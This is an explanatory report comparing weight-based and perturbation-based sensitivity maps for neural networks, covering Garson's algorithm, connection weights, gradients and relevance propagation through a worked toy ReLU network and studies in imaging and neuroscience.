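# Weight-based and perturbation-based sensitivity maps for explaining neural network decisions

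## What do weight-based and perturbation-based sensitivity maps measure?

A sensitivity map scores each input of a neural network by how much it mattered to the network's output. If the inputs are the pixels of a photograph, the scores form an image of the same size, usually a heatmap in which the pixels that mattered most are brightest. In text, each word gets a score, and in a brain scan, each voxel (a small cube of tissue) gets one. People make these maps because a trained network doesn't explain its answers. Even when a network correctly labels a scan "Alzheimer's disease", neither the doctor nor the engineer who built the network can tell from the label which part of the brain it is based on.

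The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists many names for the same object, including saliency map, pixel attribution map, feature relevance and feature contribution.

There are two main ways to calculate the scores. A weight-based method starts at the network's output and carries a value back through the internal connections to the inputs. A perturbation-based method changes part of the input, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. Both methods give one number per input and produce similar-looking pictures, but they don't measure quite the same quantity.

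### Inside a network

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers. The inputs describe one case, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the age and blood pressure of a patient. Between the inputs and the output are layers of hidden units, which perform small intermediate calculations. Each hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. A weight therefore sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and in which direction. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples, after which the weights normally stay fixed.

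If hidden units only multiplied and added, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had. To prevent this, each unit passes its sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. While a ReLU unit's sum is below zero, small changes in the sum don't affect later layers.

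A classification network ends with one output unit per class, and each unit's raw score is called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Most maps explain the logit, since the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score of "cat" fell. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated artificial images to maximize the score of one class. They also tried maximizing the probability, but found the resulting images unimpressive.

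### Two questions

If a class score were just a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would show its importance, as Simonyan and colleagues point out. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel. Each pixel affects the output through many paths, each path passes through several weights and ReLU units, and some of those units are inactive for any given image. A weight-based map combines these paths into one score per input, which measures how strongly the weights connect that input to the output.

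A perturbation-based map instead measures how much the output changes when a given input changes. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describes the classic example, an experiment by Zeiler and Fergus. They slid a small grey square across a photograph, ran the network at each position and plotted the drop in the score of the correct class. The square had very little effect over most of the picture but a huge effect in a few places, because the label "Pomeranian" depended very strongly on the dog's face. This technique, called occlusion, does not require access to the network's internals.

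The main practical difference between the families is the access they require. Gradient methods, the most common weight-based kind, need access to the model's parameters, whereas perturbation methods need only forward passes, as *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) notes. An outsider who can submit inputs to a model and read its scores can therefore still make a perturbation-based map. But perturbation methods take longer. One backward pass through the weights gives a score for every pixel, while scanning a single image with a grey square takes hundreds of runs by Bau's count.

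The perturbation question is also incomplete as it stands. If this input changes to what? Removing a pixel is impossible, since the network expects a number in that place, so the experimenter has to choose a baseline, a value that stands for the input being absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual candidates: zero, the average over the population, a value sampled from the training data, a blurred copy of the image. Zeiler and Fergus chose grey. A different choice can give a different map of the same decision, and the size of the altered patch matters as well. (Some weight-based methods need a baseline too, so the difficulty is not peculiar to perturbation.)

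A toy example from Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, shows how far apart two reasonable notions of importance can lie. A linear model forecasts someone's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05 · x1 + 10 · x2

The investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, so the forecast is 115,000 dollars. By weight, the second investment matters far more, because each dollar in it returns nearly ten times as much. But setting the first to zero lowers the forecast by 105,000 dollars, while setting the second to zero lowers it by 10,000 (the paper misprints this as 1,000). Removal therefore ranks the first investment higher. Both rankings are correct, and the investor can use the weights to decide where to put the next dollar and the removals to see how much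 each investment contributes to the forecast.

In a linear model, weight-based and perturbation-based maps can both give either the rate or the contribution. Multiplying each weight by the sum invested gives the contributions, 105,000 and 10,000. Changing each investment by one dollar, instead of removing it, gives the rates, 1.05 and 10. Converting between rates and contributions is less simple when there are ReLU units between input and output.

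### The gradient belongs to both families

The gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input at one point, fits both the weight-based and the perturbation-based definitions. Simonyan and colleagues interpret it both ways. Close to a given image, they approximate the network with a linear function whose weights are the gradient. They also say that the gradient's magnitude indicates which pixels "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most", which makes it the result of a vanishingly small perturbation.

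The gradient can correctly be read as either a weight-based or a perturbation-based measure. Ancona and colleagues write it as a sum over all paths from an input to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it. The slope of a ReLU unit is one when the unit is active and zero when it is inactive, so in a ReLU network the sum depends only on the weights and on which units are active. This sum exactly equals the change in output divided by a change in the input, in the limit as the change in the input shrinks to zero.

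Surveys classify the gradient differently. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, place it under "local perturbations" with occlusion, and list methods that propagate a score back through the network's structure separately. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, group it with the backpropagation methods and warn that "sensitivity" computed from a gradient differs in meaning from "sensitivity" computed by comparing two outputs. Gradient and perturbation methods overlap in other cases too. Agarwal, Jabbari et al. (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, and a variant of LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies. They proved that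 the two converge on the same explanation as the number of copies grows.

This report classes the gradient as weight-based because, once the network has processed the input, a single backward pass through the weights produces it, without a second run on a changed input. This is only a convention, so anyone comparing "gradient methods" with "perturbation methods" across papers should check how each paper classifies the gradient.

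### One decision or a whole dataset

A map can describe one decision or summarise many. A map for one patient's scan, for example, is meant to show why the network diagnosed Alzheimer's disease in that patient. Finding which brain regions the network relies on in general requires a ranking over the whole dataset. Rahman and colleagues regard this ranking as much harder to obtain, since it has to relate all of the model's predictions to one another.

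An explanation of one decision can differ from a ranking over many decisions without contradicting it, because an input that settles a rare case may matter little in thousands of ordinary ones. Averaging can also mix different strategies that a network uses. Samek and Müller describe an analysis of an image classifier in which researchers made a heatmap for each horse picture, sorted the heatmaps into clusters, and found four strategies. In some pictures the classifier relied on the horse and its rider, and in others on wooden hurdles and similar surroundings. The remaining two clusters both centred on a copyright tag, one in portrait-format pictures and the other in landscape-format ones. A single averaged heatmap would have combined all four strategies and described no actual decision.

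Some weight-based maps cannot describe an individual decision. A static weight map depends only on the trained weights, not on which ReLU units a given input activates, so it is the same for every input. At best, it ranks input features for the network as a whole.

The usual terms for this distinction are "local" (one decision) and "global" (the whole dataset). Ancona and colleagues, however, use the same terms for the contrast in the investment example. They call the rate at a point "local" and the contribution measured against a baseline "global", so a "global" map in their sense still concerns one input.

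### Faithful and plausible maps

A sensitivity map can be convincing but wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that much of the literature had conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge has no cue to distrust it.

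Maps are most useful in the opposite case, when they are faithful but implausible. The copyright tag example above comes from a classifier that had won the PASCAL VOC image recognition competition. Many horse pictures in the competition's dataset carried a photographer's watermark, and the classifier had learned to rely on it. The heatmap highlighted a line of text in the corner, which looks absurd as an explanation of "horse", but it correctly showed what the classifier was using and exposed a flaw that the organisers and participants had missed for years.

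Nobody can therefore establish that a map is faithful just by looking at it. The chapter *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of a dog beside a book, which a network labelled "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Grad-CAM, a gradient method that scores coarse regions instead of single pixels, highlighted only the area of the book. The chapter says this makes no sense, which may be right, but the picture alone cannot show whether the map failed or the network really used the book.

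Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement of the explanations nor human-made answer keys, because both measure what people expect the model to do. They also reject better human performance with an explanation as evidence that the explanation is faithful. For example, a system could highlight random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were chosen at random.

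Researchers can only judge a map's faithfulness from indirect evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers assess faithfulness for language models through proxies because the decision process is not directly observable, and that different proxies rest on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a perfectly faithful explanation is probably unattainable, since any summary of a complicated calculation loses something. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems the only workable standard for sensitivity maps, which compress millions of operations into one number per input.

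### A network small enough to check by hand

With a very small network, anyone can follow the whole calculation and compare a map with what actually happens. The following one has three inputs, three hidden units and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x3)
- h3 = ReLU(−x3)
- y = 1 − h1 + h2 + h3

The part with x1 and x2 comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), and the part with x3 is an addition. The decision to explain is the output at (1, 1, 0.5), and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). The table gives every value at both points and at a third point where x3 has the opposite sign.

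| Input (x1, x2, x3) | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Swapping the values of x1 and x2 never changes the output, because they enter the network only through their sum. The term 1 − h1 rises with that sum until the sum reaches 1. Beyond that point, h1 stays at 0 and the term stays at its maximum. Either input can bring the term to its maximum alone, by taking the value 1 while the other stays at 0. At (1, 1, 0.5), both inputs are 1, so their sum is twice what is required to reach the maximum.

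The third input, x3, works separately from the other two. The hidden unit h2 equals x3 when x3 is positive and is zero otherwise, while h3 equals −x3 when x3 is negative and is zero otherwise. Their sum is therefore the absolute value of x3. Values of 0.5 and −0.5 raise the output equally, and x3 adds nothing only when it is zero.

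## How is the weight an input carries through a network calculated?

The small network above has only four paths from an input to the output. The strength of each path is the product of the weights along it:

| Path | Weight into the hidden unit | Weight out of it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → y | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| x2 → h1 → y | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| x3 → h2 → y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x3 → h3 → y | −1 | 1 | −1 |

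The network also has two biases of 1, one added inside h1 and one at the output. Nearly all weight-based methods combine path products. They differ in whether they keep the minus signs, which paths they count and whether they multiply the result by the input's value.

### Garson's algorithm

In 1991, when most networks had a single hidden layer, Garson proposed dividing each hidden unit among its inputs. Let w_ih be the weight from input i to hidden unit h, and v_h the weight from h to the output. An input's share of a hidden unit is the size of its weight, ignoring the sign, divided by the total size of all the weights into that unit:

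share of input i in unit h = |w_ih| / Σ_k |w_kh|

An input's score is the sum of its shares over all the hidden units, divided by the total for all inputs, so the scores sum to one. In the small network, x1 and x2 each have half of h1, and x3 has all of h2 and h3. Their shares add up to 1/2, 1/2 and 2, for a total of 3, so the scores are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

As written, this calculation stops at the hidden layer, so a hidden unit with almost no effect on the output counts as much as one that dominates it. Two published forms of the algorithm differ on exactly this point, and Ding, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, print both. The form they attribute to Garson uses whole path products:

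Σ_h ( |w_ih · v_h| / Σ_k |w_kh · v_h| )

The output weight seems to matter here, but the same |v_h| stands above and below the line, so it cancels and leaves the plain shares. In the modified form, the output weight multiplies the finished share and therefore survives:

Σ_h ( |v_h| · |w_ih| / Σ_k |w_kh| )

Both forms give 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 for the small network because all its output weights have size 1. If the weight from h1 to the output were −10 instead of −1, x1 and x2 could move the output ten times as far. The cancelling form would still give the same values, but the modified form would give 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6.

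The difference can reverse a ranking. Ding and colleagues trained a network with six hidden units to predict how fast a pair of enzymes removes the colour from a dye. Its three inputs were the ratio of the two enzymes, the concentration of the dye (the substrate) and the concentration of the reaction's product. The cancelling form ranks the substrate first, with 52% to the enzyme ratio's 21%, while the modified form ranks the enzyme ratio first, with 55% to the substrate's 38%. In the published weights, one hidden unit has an output weight of 12.8, while the other five together have about 1.4. The substrate ranks first under the cancelling form because it accounts for roughly four fifths of the input weight in three of the weak units, and that form counts them as equal to the strong one.

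A percentage reported as "Garson importance" is hard to interpret without the formula, because the formula varies between papers. *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites Using Artificial Neural Networks* leaves out the output weights, and *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* includes them, yet both name Garson as the source. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* gives a formula with squared weights that matches neither.

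Both forms also discard the signs. NeuralNetTools, a package for the R programming language, includes Garson's algorithm. According to its documentation on CRAN, the R package archive, the scores cannot show whether an input raises or lowers the output. The package's function accepts only networks with one hidden layer and one output.

### Connection weights

Olden and Jackson's method, which ecologists took up in the early 2000s, keeps the signs and skips the division into shares. It adds up the path products as they are:

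connection weight of input i = Σ_h w_ih · v_h

In the small network, x1 and x2 each have one path, and the product of the weights along it is 1. The input x3 has two paths, and their products add up to 1 · 1 + (−1) · 1 = 0. The scores are therefore 1, 1 and 0.

Keeping the signs makes sense when an input pushes the output in opposite directions at once. In Ding and colleagues' network, the concentration of the product has a path through one hidden unit whose weights multiply to −4.9, and another through the strong unit whose weights multiply to +2.5. Adding the four smaller paths gives a total of −3.6. Absolute values would count the two opposing paths as if they reinforced each other. Ding and colleagues' printed formula has absolute value bars, but multiplying out their published weights shows that they used signed products.

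But x3 shows that cancelling can also be wrong. Its two paths run through h2 and h3, which are never active at the same time. Its connection weight of 0 suggests that x3 is irrelevant, while Garson's algorithm ranks it first. In fact, any nonzero value of x3 raises the output.

The underlying limitation is that the method ignores every bias and every activation function (the nonlinear function in each unit), as Koenen and Wright (2023) point out in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*. As a result, even the sign of a connection weight can be misleading. Ding and colleagues, who call the method the most accurate of those in common use, obtained a connection weight of +10.2 for the substrate, a dye, which would mean that more dye speeds up the reaction. But when they varied the inputs and plotted the network's predictions, the predicted rate fell as the amount of dye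 rose, as it did in their experiments.

The published weights suggest an explanation. Most of the +10.2 comes from the strong hidden unit, which has a bias of 5.0. The absolute values of its three input weights add up to 3.8, and the inputs range from −1 to 1, so the unit's sum never drops below about 1.2. If the hidden units follow an S-shaped curve, as was usual in such networks, most of the strong unit's range lies on the flat upper part of the curve. There, changing an input barely changes the unit's output, so the large output weight has little change to multiply.

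Unlike Garson's shares, connection weights extend easily to deeper networks. Koenen and Wright write the calculation layer by layer. Starting with a score of 1 at the output, each unit's score is the sum, over the units it feeds, of the connecting weight times that unit's score:

R_i = Σ_j w_ij · R_j

The result is a static weight map.

### Weight times input

A weight is a rate, so it depends on the units of measurement. If a network receives a patient's age in months instead of years, the weight for age must be twelve times smaller to produce the same output, although age matters as much as before. The product of the weight and the input stays the same, because the input is twelve times larger. In a linear model, this product is also the amount the input adds to the output, like the 105,000 dollars from the first investment in the earlier example.

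*Visual Neural Decomposition to Explain Multivariate Data Sets* (2020) applies the same idea inside a network. It ranks the inputs to a hidden unit by their weight times their average value, because even a large weight has little effect if the input is usually close to zero.

Brain imaging researchers call this product an "importance map". Polyn and colleagues used such maps in 2005, and later studies adapted them. In *Focus on the Breath* (2020), Weng, Lewis-Peacock and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 16 people to recognise from a brain scan whether the person was attending to their breath, letting their mind wander or in one of three other states. The classifiers had no hidden layer, so each voxel had one weight per state, which the researchers multiplied by the voxel's average activity during that state.

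They measured activity relative to its mean, so a voxel can have negative activity. They said a voxel had "positive importance" if its weight and activity were both positive, and "negative importance" if both were negative. The product of the two is positive in either case, so both kinds of voxel are evidence for the state, and the labels only indicate whether the voxel was more or less active than usual. Voxels whose weight and activity have opposite signs are evidence against the state and belong to neither group. The maps differed greatly between people. Among the 14 participants whose states the classifiers could reliably tell apart, no voxel was important in more than ten, and most were important in only one to three.

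An importance map of this kind depends on both the weights and the average input over all the scans of one state.

For networks with hidden units, Koenen and Wright suggest multiplying the connection weights by the input. At (1, 1, 0.5), the products are 1, 1 and 0, which sum to 2, while the output is 1.5. The products no longer add up to the output because connection weights include paths that are closed for this input.

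### The gradient as a sum over active paths

The gradient counts only the open paths. To see why, take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and raise input i by an amount δ, small enough that no unit switches on or off. The sum inside hidden unit h changes by w_ih · δ. If the unit is active, its output changes by the same amount, and if it is inactive, its output stays at zero. Let s_h be 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. Through unit h, the output of the network then changes by w_ih · s_h · v_h · δ. Adding up the hidden units and dividing by δ gives the gradient:

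gradient of input i = Σ_h w_ih · s_h · v_h

With more hidden layers, the change branches at every unit, and the change along each branch is multiplied by another weight and another s. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every path from the input to the output. Each term is the product of the weights along its path if all the units on the path are active, and zero otherwise. The gradient of a ReLU network is therefore the sum of these products over the active paths.

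Connection weights are the same sum with every s set to 1, so that every path is open. They are therefore the exact gradient of a network with the same weights but no ReLU functions.

At (1, 1, 0.5), the sum inside h1 is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so h1 is inactive and closes the only paths from x1 and x2. The sum inside h2 is 0.5 and the sum inside h3 is −0.5, which leaves x3 with one open path, through h2. The gradient is 0, 0 and 1. At (1, 1, −0.5), h3 takes over from h2 and the gradient becomes 0, 0 and −1. (Exactly at x3 = 0, a ReLU unit has no defined slope, and software usually substitutes zero.)

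For smooth activation functions, s_h is the slope of the function at the unit's current sum instead of 1 or 0. If all the hidden units in a single layer had the same slope, ranking the inputs by connection weights or by gradients would give the same order. The more the slopes differ, the less the weights alone show about an input's influence. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) expresses doubt that measures built from weight products work in deep networks, because a unit's outgoing weights don't indicate its importance when the unit is inactive.

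The weights alone can still give an upper bound on the gradient. If no activation function has a slope greater than 1, closing paths can only remove terms from the sum, so the gradient cannot exceed the sum of the absolute path products. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) proves such a bound for hidden units, with a measure inspired by Garson's algorithm, and the same reasoning applies to inputs. In the small network, the bounds are 1, 1 and 2. The first two are exact because the gradients of x1 and x2 reach 1 when h1 is active. The bound for x3 is twice as large as necessary because its two paths are never open together.

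Gradients can also describe an input's effect across a whole dataset. In *NeuralSens*, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022) calculate the gradient for every case in the data, then take the mean, the standard deviation and the square root of the mean square. If x3 is positive in half the cases and negative in the other half, its mean gradient is 0, like its connection weight. But the standard deviation and the root mean square are both 1, which shows that x3 matters in every case and that its effect changes direction. Pizarroso and colleagues recommend putting all inputs on a common scale first, because gradients, like weights, depend on the units of measurement.

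Floren, Naylor and colleagues (2015), in *Accurately decoding visual information from fMRI data obtained in a realistic virtual environment*, applied this kind of sensitivity analysis to brain scans. Their classifiers predicted how many animated characters, from one to six, a person moving through a virtual town was looking at. The predictions were correct 58% to 93% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Gradient-based scores for the voxels showed a more varied pattern of informative regions than two standard mapping techniques did.

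Many image maps show the absolute value of the gradient, which, as in Garson's algorithm, hides the direction of the effect. Some methods also change how the backward pass treats ReLU units. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) compares two of them with the ordinary gradient. The ordinary gradient stops at every unit that was inactive in the forward pass. DeconvNet stops wherever the value coming back is negative, whether or not the unit was active. Guided backpropagation stops if the unit was inactive or the value is negative. In the small network, the values arriving at h1, h2 and h3 are −1, 1 and 1. DeconvNet therefore blocks h1 but lets both of x3's paths through, and they cancel, so every input scores 0. Guided backpropagation blocks h1 and h3 and gives 0, 0 and 1, the same as the gradient here. These rules can produce cleaner pictures, but the results are not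 gradients, so they don't measure the effect of a small change in the input.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying each gradient by the value of its input extends "weight times input" to networks with hidden units. For the input (1, 1, 0.5), the scores are 0 · 1 = 0, 0 · 1 = 0 and 1 · 0.5 = 0.5.

The aim is to divide the output among the inputs, and Koenen and Wright derive the method from a Taylor approximation, which replaces a curved function by a straight line near one point. Extending that line from the actual input x back to an input of all zeros gives

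f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σ_i x_i · gradient_i

The method then ignores f(0), the output for the all-zero input, and the error of the approximation.

In a ReLU network there is an exact version as well. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is a linear function with a constant term:

f(x) = Σ_i x_i · gradient_i + c

The constant c is the sum of the biases, each multiplied by the sum of the weight products over the active paths from its unit to the output. The output's own bias counts in full. At (1, 1, 0.5), the bias in h1 has no active path to the output, so only the output bias contributes to c, and the total is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, as expected.

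This division depends on where the input's scale places zero. Suppose someone records x3 on a scale that starts ten units lower, so that 0.5 becomes 10.5, and adjusts the biases of h2 and h3 to compensate. The network gives the same outputs and the gradient of x3 is still 1, but gradient times input now gives x3 a score of 10.5 instead of 0.5. Koenen and Wright list several methods with this weakness, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, although both let the user choose a baseline other than zero. Weng and colleagues measured voxel activity relative to its mean, so zero already stood for ordinary activity.

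### Relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output score itself and share it out backwards. The output unit begins with a relevance equal to its score. It passes this relevance to the units that feed it, which pass it on in turn until it reaches the inputs. The main requirement is conservation, meaning that the relevances in every layer add up to the output:

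f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i = …

where j runs over the units of one layer and i over the units of the layer below.

Bach and colleagues show that conservation alone does not determine the scores. In a linear model without a bias, two inputs might contribute 3 and −2, giving an output of 1. Dividing the output in proportion to the absolute sizes of these contributions, as Garson's algorithm does for a hidden unit, would give the inputs scores of 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to 1, but the second score is positive even though that input is evidence against the class. Scores of 3 and −2 also add up to 1 and have the right signs. Bach and colleagues therefore define relevance propagation as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy.

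The basic rule divides each unit's relevance in proportion to what the units below contributed to its sum. Write a_i for the output of unit i, or for the input's value in the lowest layer, and z_j for the sum inside unit j, including its bias. Then unit j passes to unit i the relevance

R_i←j = (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j

and the relevance of unit i is the total it receives from all the units it feeds.

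At (1, 1, 0.5), the output unit starts with a relevance of 1.5. Its sum is also 1.5, made up of 0 from h1, 0.5 from h2, 0 from h3 and 1 from the bias. The hidden units therefore receive:

- h1: (0 / 1.5) · 1.5 = 0
- h2: (0.5 / 1.5) · 1.5 = 0.5
- h3: (0 / 1.5) · 1.5 = 0

The remaining 1 stays with the output bias. Since h1 and h3 have no relevance, they pass nothing down. The sum inside h2 is 0.5, all of it from x3, so x3 receives (0.5 / 0.5) · 0.5 = 0.5. The final scores are 0, 0 and 0.5, the same as those from gradient times input.

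The two methods agree on every input to every ReLU network, which Koenen and Wright credit to Ancona and colleagues. Suppose each unit j in some layer has relevance R_j = a_j · g_j, where a_j is its output and g_j is the gradient of the score with respect to that output. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the score and the gradient is 1. An active ReLU unit has a_j = z_j, so R_j / z_j = g_j, and it passes a_i · w_ij · g_j to unit i in the layer below. An inactive unit has an output of zero, so it has no relevance to pass. Unit i therefore receives a_i times the sum of w_ij · g_j over the active units. By the path argument above, that sum is unit i's gradient, g_i, so R_i = a_i · g_i. The same step applies to each layer down to the inputs.

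Biases are the reason that conservation holds only approximately. A bias is part of a unit's sum, so it claims a part of the unit's relevance, and no input receives that part. According to Bach and colleagues, the relevance that unit j passes on is

Σ_i R_i←j = R_j · (1 − b_j / z_j)

where b_j is the bias. They note that a bias can inject relevance as well as absorb it. The input (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) is an example of both. There h1 is active with an output of 0.5, and the network's output is 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The output bias absorbs a relevance of 1. The relevance of h1 is −0.5, and the bias inside h1 takes −1 of it, which leaves +0.5 for x1 and x2 to share. The inputs receive 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and these happen to add up to the output because the two biases cancel.

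At (1, 1, 0.5), by contrast, two thirds of the output goes to the bias and none to x1 and x2. The bias's 1 remains in the output only because x1 and x2 have switched h1 off. At (0, 0, 0), the output bias is the same, but h1 is active and subtracts 1, so the output is 0. The attribution obscures this dependence because it seems to imply that the network would produce a 1 on its own. Bach and colleagues allow the user to redistribute the bias's relevance to the units below. Sharing it equally would restore the total, but it would also give 1/3 each to h1 and h3, which are inactive.

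A second difficulty is that the basic rule divides by z_j, which can be close to zero. If a unit with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 10 and −9.9, its sum is 0.1, and it passes down relevances of 100 and −99. (The basic rule alone can't create this situation in a ReLU network, because R_j / z_j is then the gradient. Redistributing the biases can.) The epsilon rule prevents such extremes by moving the denominator away from zero:

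R_i←j = a_i · w_ij / (z_j + ε) · R_j for z_j ≥ 0, and a_i · w_ij / (z_j − ε) · R_j for z_j < 0

The stabiliser ε absorbs some relevance, just as a bias does, and its size can change the scores a lot. Koenen and Wright's software uses 0.01 by default, which gives x3 a score of about 0.49. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used ε = 1 in the last layers of networks that classified images of tissue. With that value in every layer of the small network, h2 receives 0.5 / 2.5 · 1.5 = 0.3 and x3 receives 0.5 / 1.5 · 0.3 = 0.1. Users sometimes want this loss, since a large ε suppresses weak and contradictory contributions and leaves a sparser map, as Nielsen and colleagues explain. But the scores then no longer add up to the output, or even to the part of it that the biases don't absorb.

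Bach and colleagues also offer a rule that needs no stabiliser. It divides each positive contribution by the sum of the positive ones and each negative contribution by the sum of the negative ones, then multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, where α and β must add up to 1. With α = 2 and β = −1, the unit in the previous example passes down 2 and −1 instead of 100 and −99. The user's choice of α and β determines how much weight the map gives to evidence against the class. Relevance propagation is therefore a family of maps, and a heatmap is reproducible only if its makers state the rule used for each layer.

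### What the calculation costs

Adding up the paths one by one is impractical in a large network. With 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units and one output, there are 100 million paths but only 30,100 weights. A backward pass works layer by layer instead, calculating one value for each unit and reusing it for every path through that unit. It therefore uses each weight only once.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Passes through the network |
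|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garson's algorithm | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | none |
| Connection weights | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Connection weights times input | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | one forward, one backward |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | one forward, one backward |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | one forward, one backward |
| Relevance propagation, ε = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | one forward, one backward |

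Garson's algorithm and connection weights need one calculation, which applies to every case. The gradient and relevance propagation need a forward pass to find which units are active. The network's prediction already requires that pass, so each explanation adds one backward pass. Summarizing a whole dataset means repeating these passes for every case, and Pizarroso and colleagues list computing time as a disadvantage of gradients compared with Garson's and Olden's methods.

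## How is the effect of perturbing an input calculated?

At (1, 1, 0.5), the small network's output is 1.5. If x3 becomes 0 and the other two inputs stay as they are, h2 falls from 0.5 to 0 and the output falls to 1. The perturbation score of x3 is therefore 0.5.

Every perturbation method involves four choices: which inputs to change together, what to put in their place, which output to read and how to combine the runs. Sarpong and Commey write the first two as one formula:

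altered input = z ⊙ x + (1 − z) ⊙ x′

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The mask z has one number for each entry of x, where 1 keeps the entry, 0 replaces it with the baseline value and anything in between mixes the two. The calculation above used the mask (1, 1, 0) and a baseline of zero. In the simplest methods, the score is the output for x minus the output for the altered input.

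Many perturbation methods measure the change in a class's probability instead of its logit (the value before the softmax), and this choice can change the map. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf et al., 2017) compared the two for a picture of elephants whose three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. The logit maps for the three classes looked much alike, since the three kinds share most of their features. The probability maps differed and showed that the network used the ears to distinguish between the classes.

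### Changing one variable across a dataset

Ecologists who modelled species and habitats with small networks used the "Perturb" method. They added noise to one variable, commonly between 10% and 50% of its value, left the others unchanged and recorded how much the network's error grew over the dataset. The variable whose noise increased the error most ranked first.

The result depends on the amount of noise. At (1, 1, 0.5), noise of up to 50% varies x3 between 0.25 and 0.75, which changes the output by up to 0.25. The same noise in x1 keeps x1 + x2 at or above 1.5, so h1 stays at 0 and the output doesn't change.

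Shuffling avoids the need to choose a noise level. The analyst randomly reassigns one variable's values among the cases and measures how much the error rises, usually averaging over several shuffles. The variable keeps its usual range, but its values are no longer related to the cases they are assigned to. This measures the effect of the variable's variation within the dataset. Suppose x3 is 0.5 in half the cases and −0.5 in the other half. Both values add 0.5 to the output, so shuffling changes nothing and x3 scores 0, although setting x3 to zero would lower every output by 0.5.

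Noise can also score many inputs at once, as a study of brain recordings shows. Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization*, trained networks on EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp. The networks had to tell whether a person was moving the left hand, the right hand or the feet, or resting. A single voltage at a single moment means little in such a recording, so the researchers perturbed the strength of its rhythms instead:

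1. They used a Fourier transform to split each recording into waves of different frequencies, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its timing).
2. They added random noise with mean 0 and variance 1 to the amplitudes and left the phases alone.
3. They transformed the result back into a recording and ran the network on it.
4. They noted how much each class's output changed, reading it just before the softmax.
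5. After 400 rounds of noise, they correlated the noise in each amplitude with the change in each output.

Since all the amplitudes change together, a single round can't isolate the effect of any one of them. But over 400 rounds, the noise in the other amplitudes tends to average out. The noise has the same spread for every amplitude, so if the output responds roughly linearly, the correlations for one class rank the amplitudes by their effect.

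The scores form a map of the scalp for each frequency band. In an example for the alpha band (7 to 13 Hz), weaker rhythms over the hand area on the left side of the brain raised the output for "right hand", and weaker rhythms over the right side lowered it. Schirrmeister and colleagues had already mapped the correlation between the natural strength of each rhythm and the activity of the network's units, but a unit might respond to something else that rises and falls with the rhythm. They ruled this out by adding the noise themselves.

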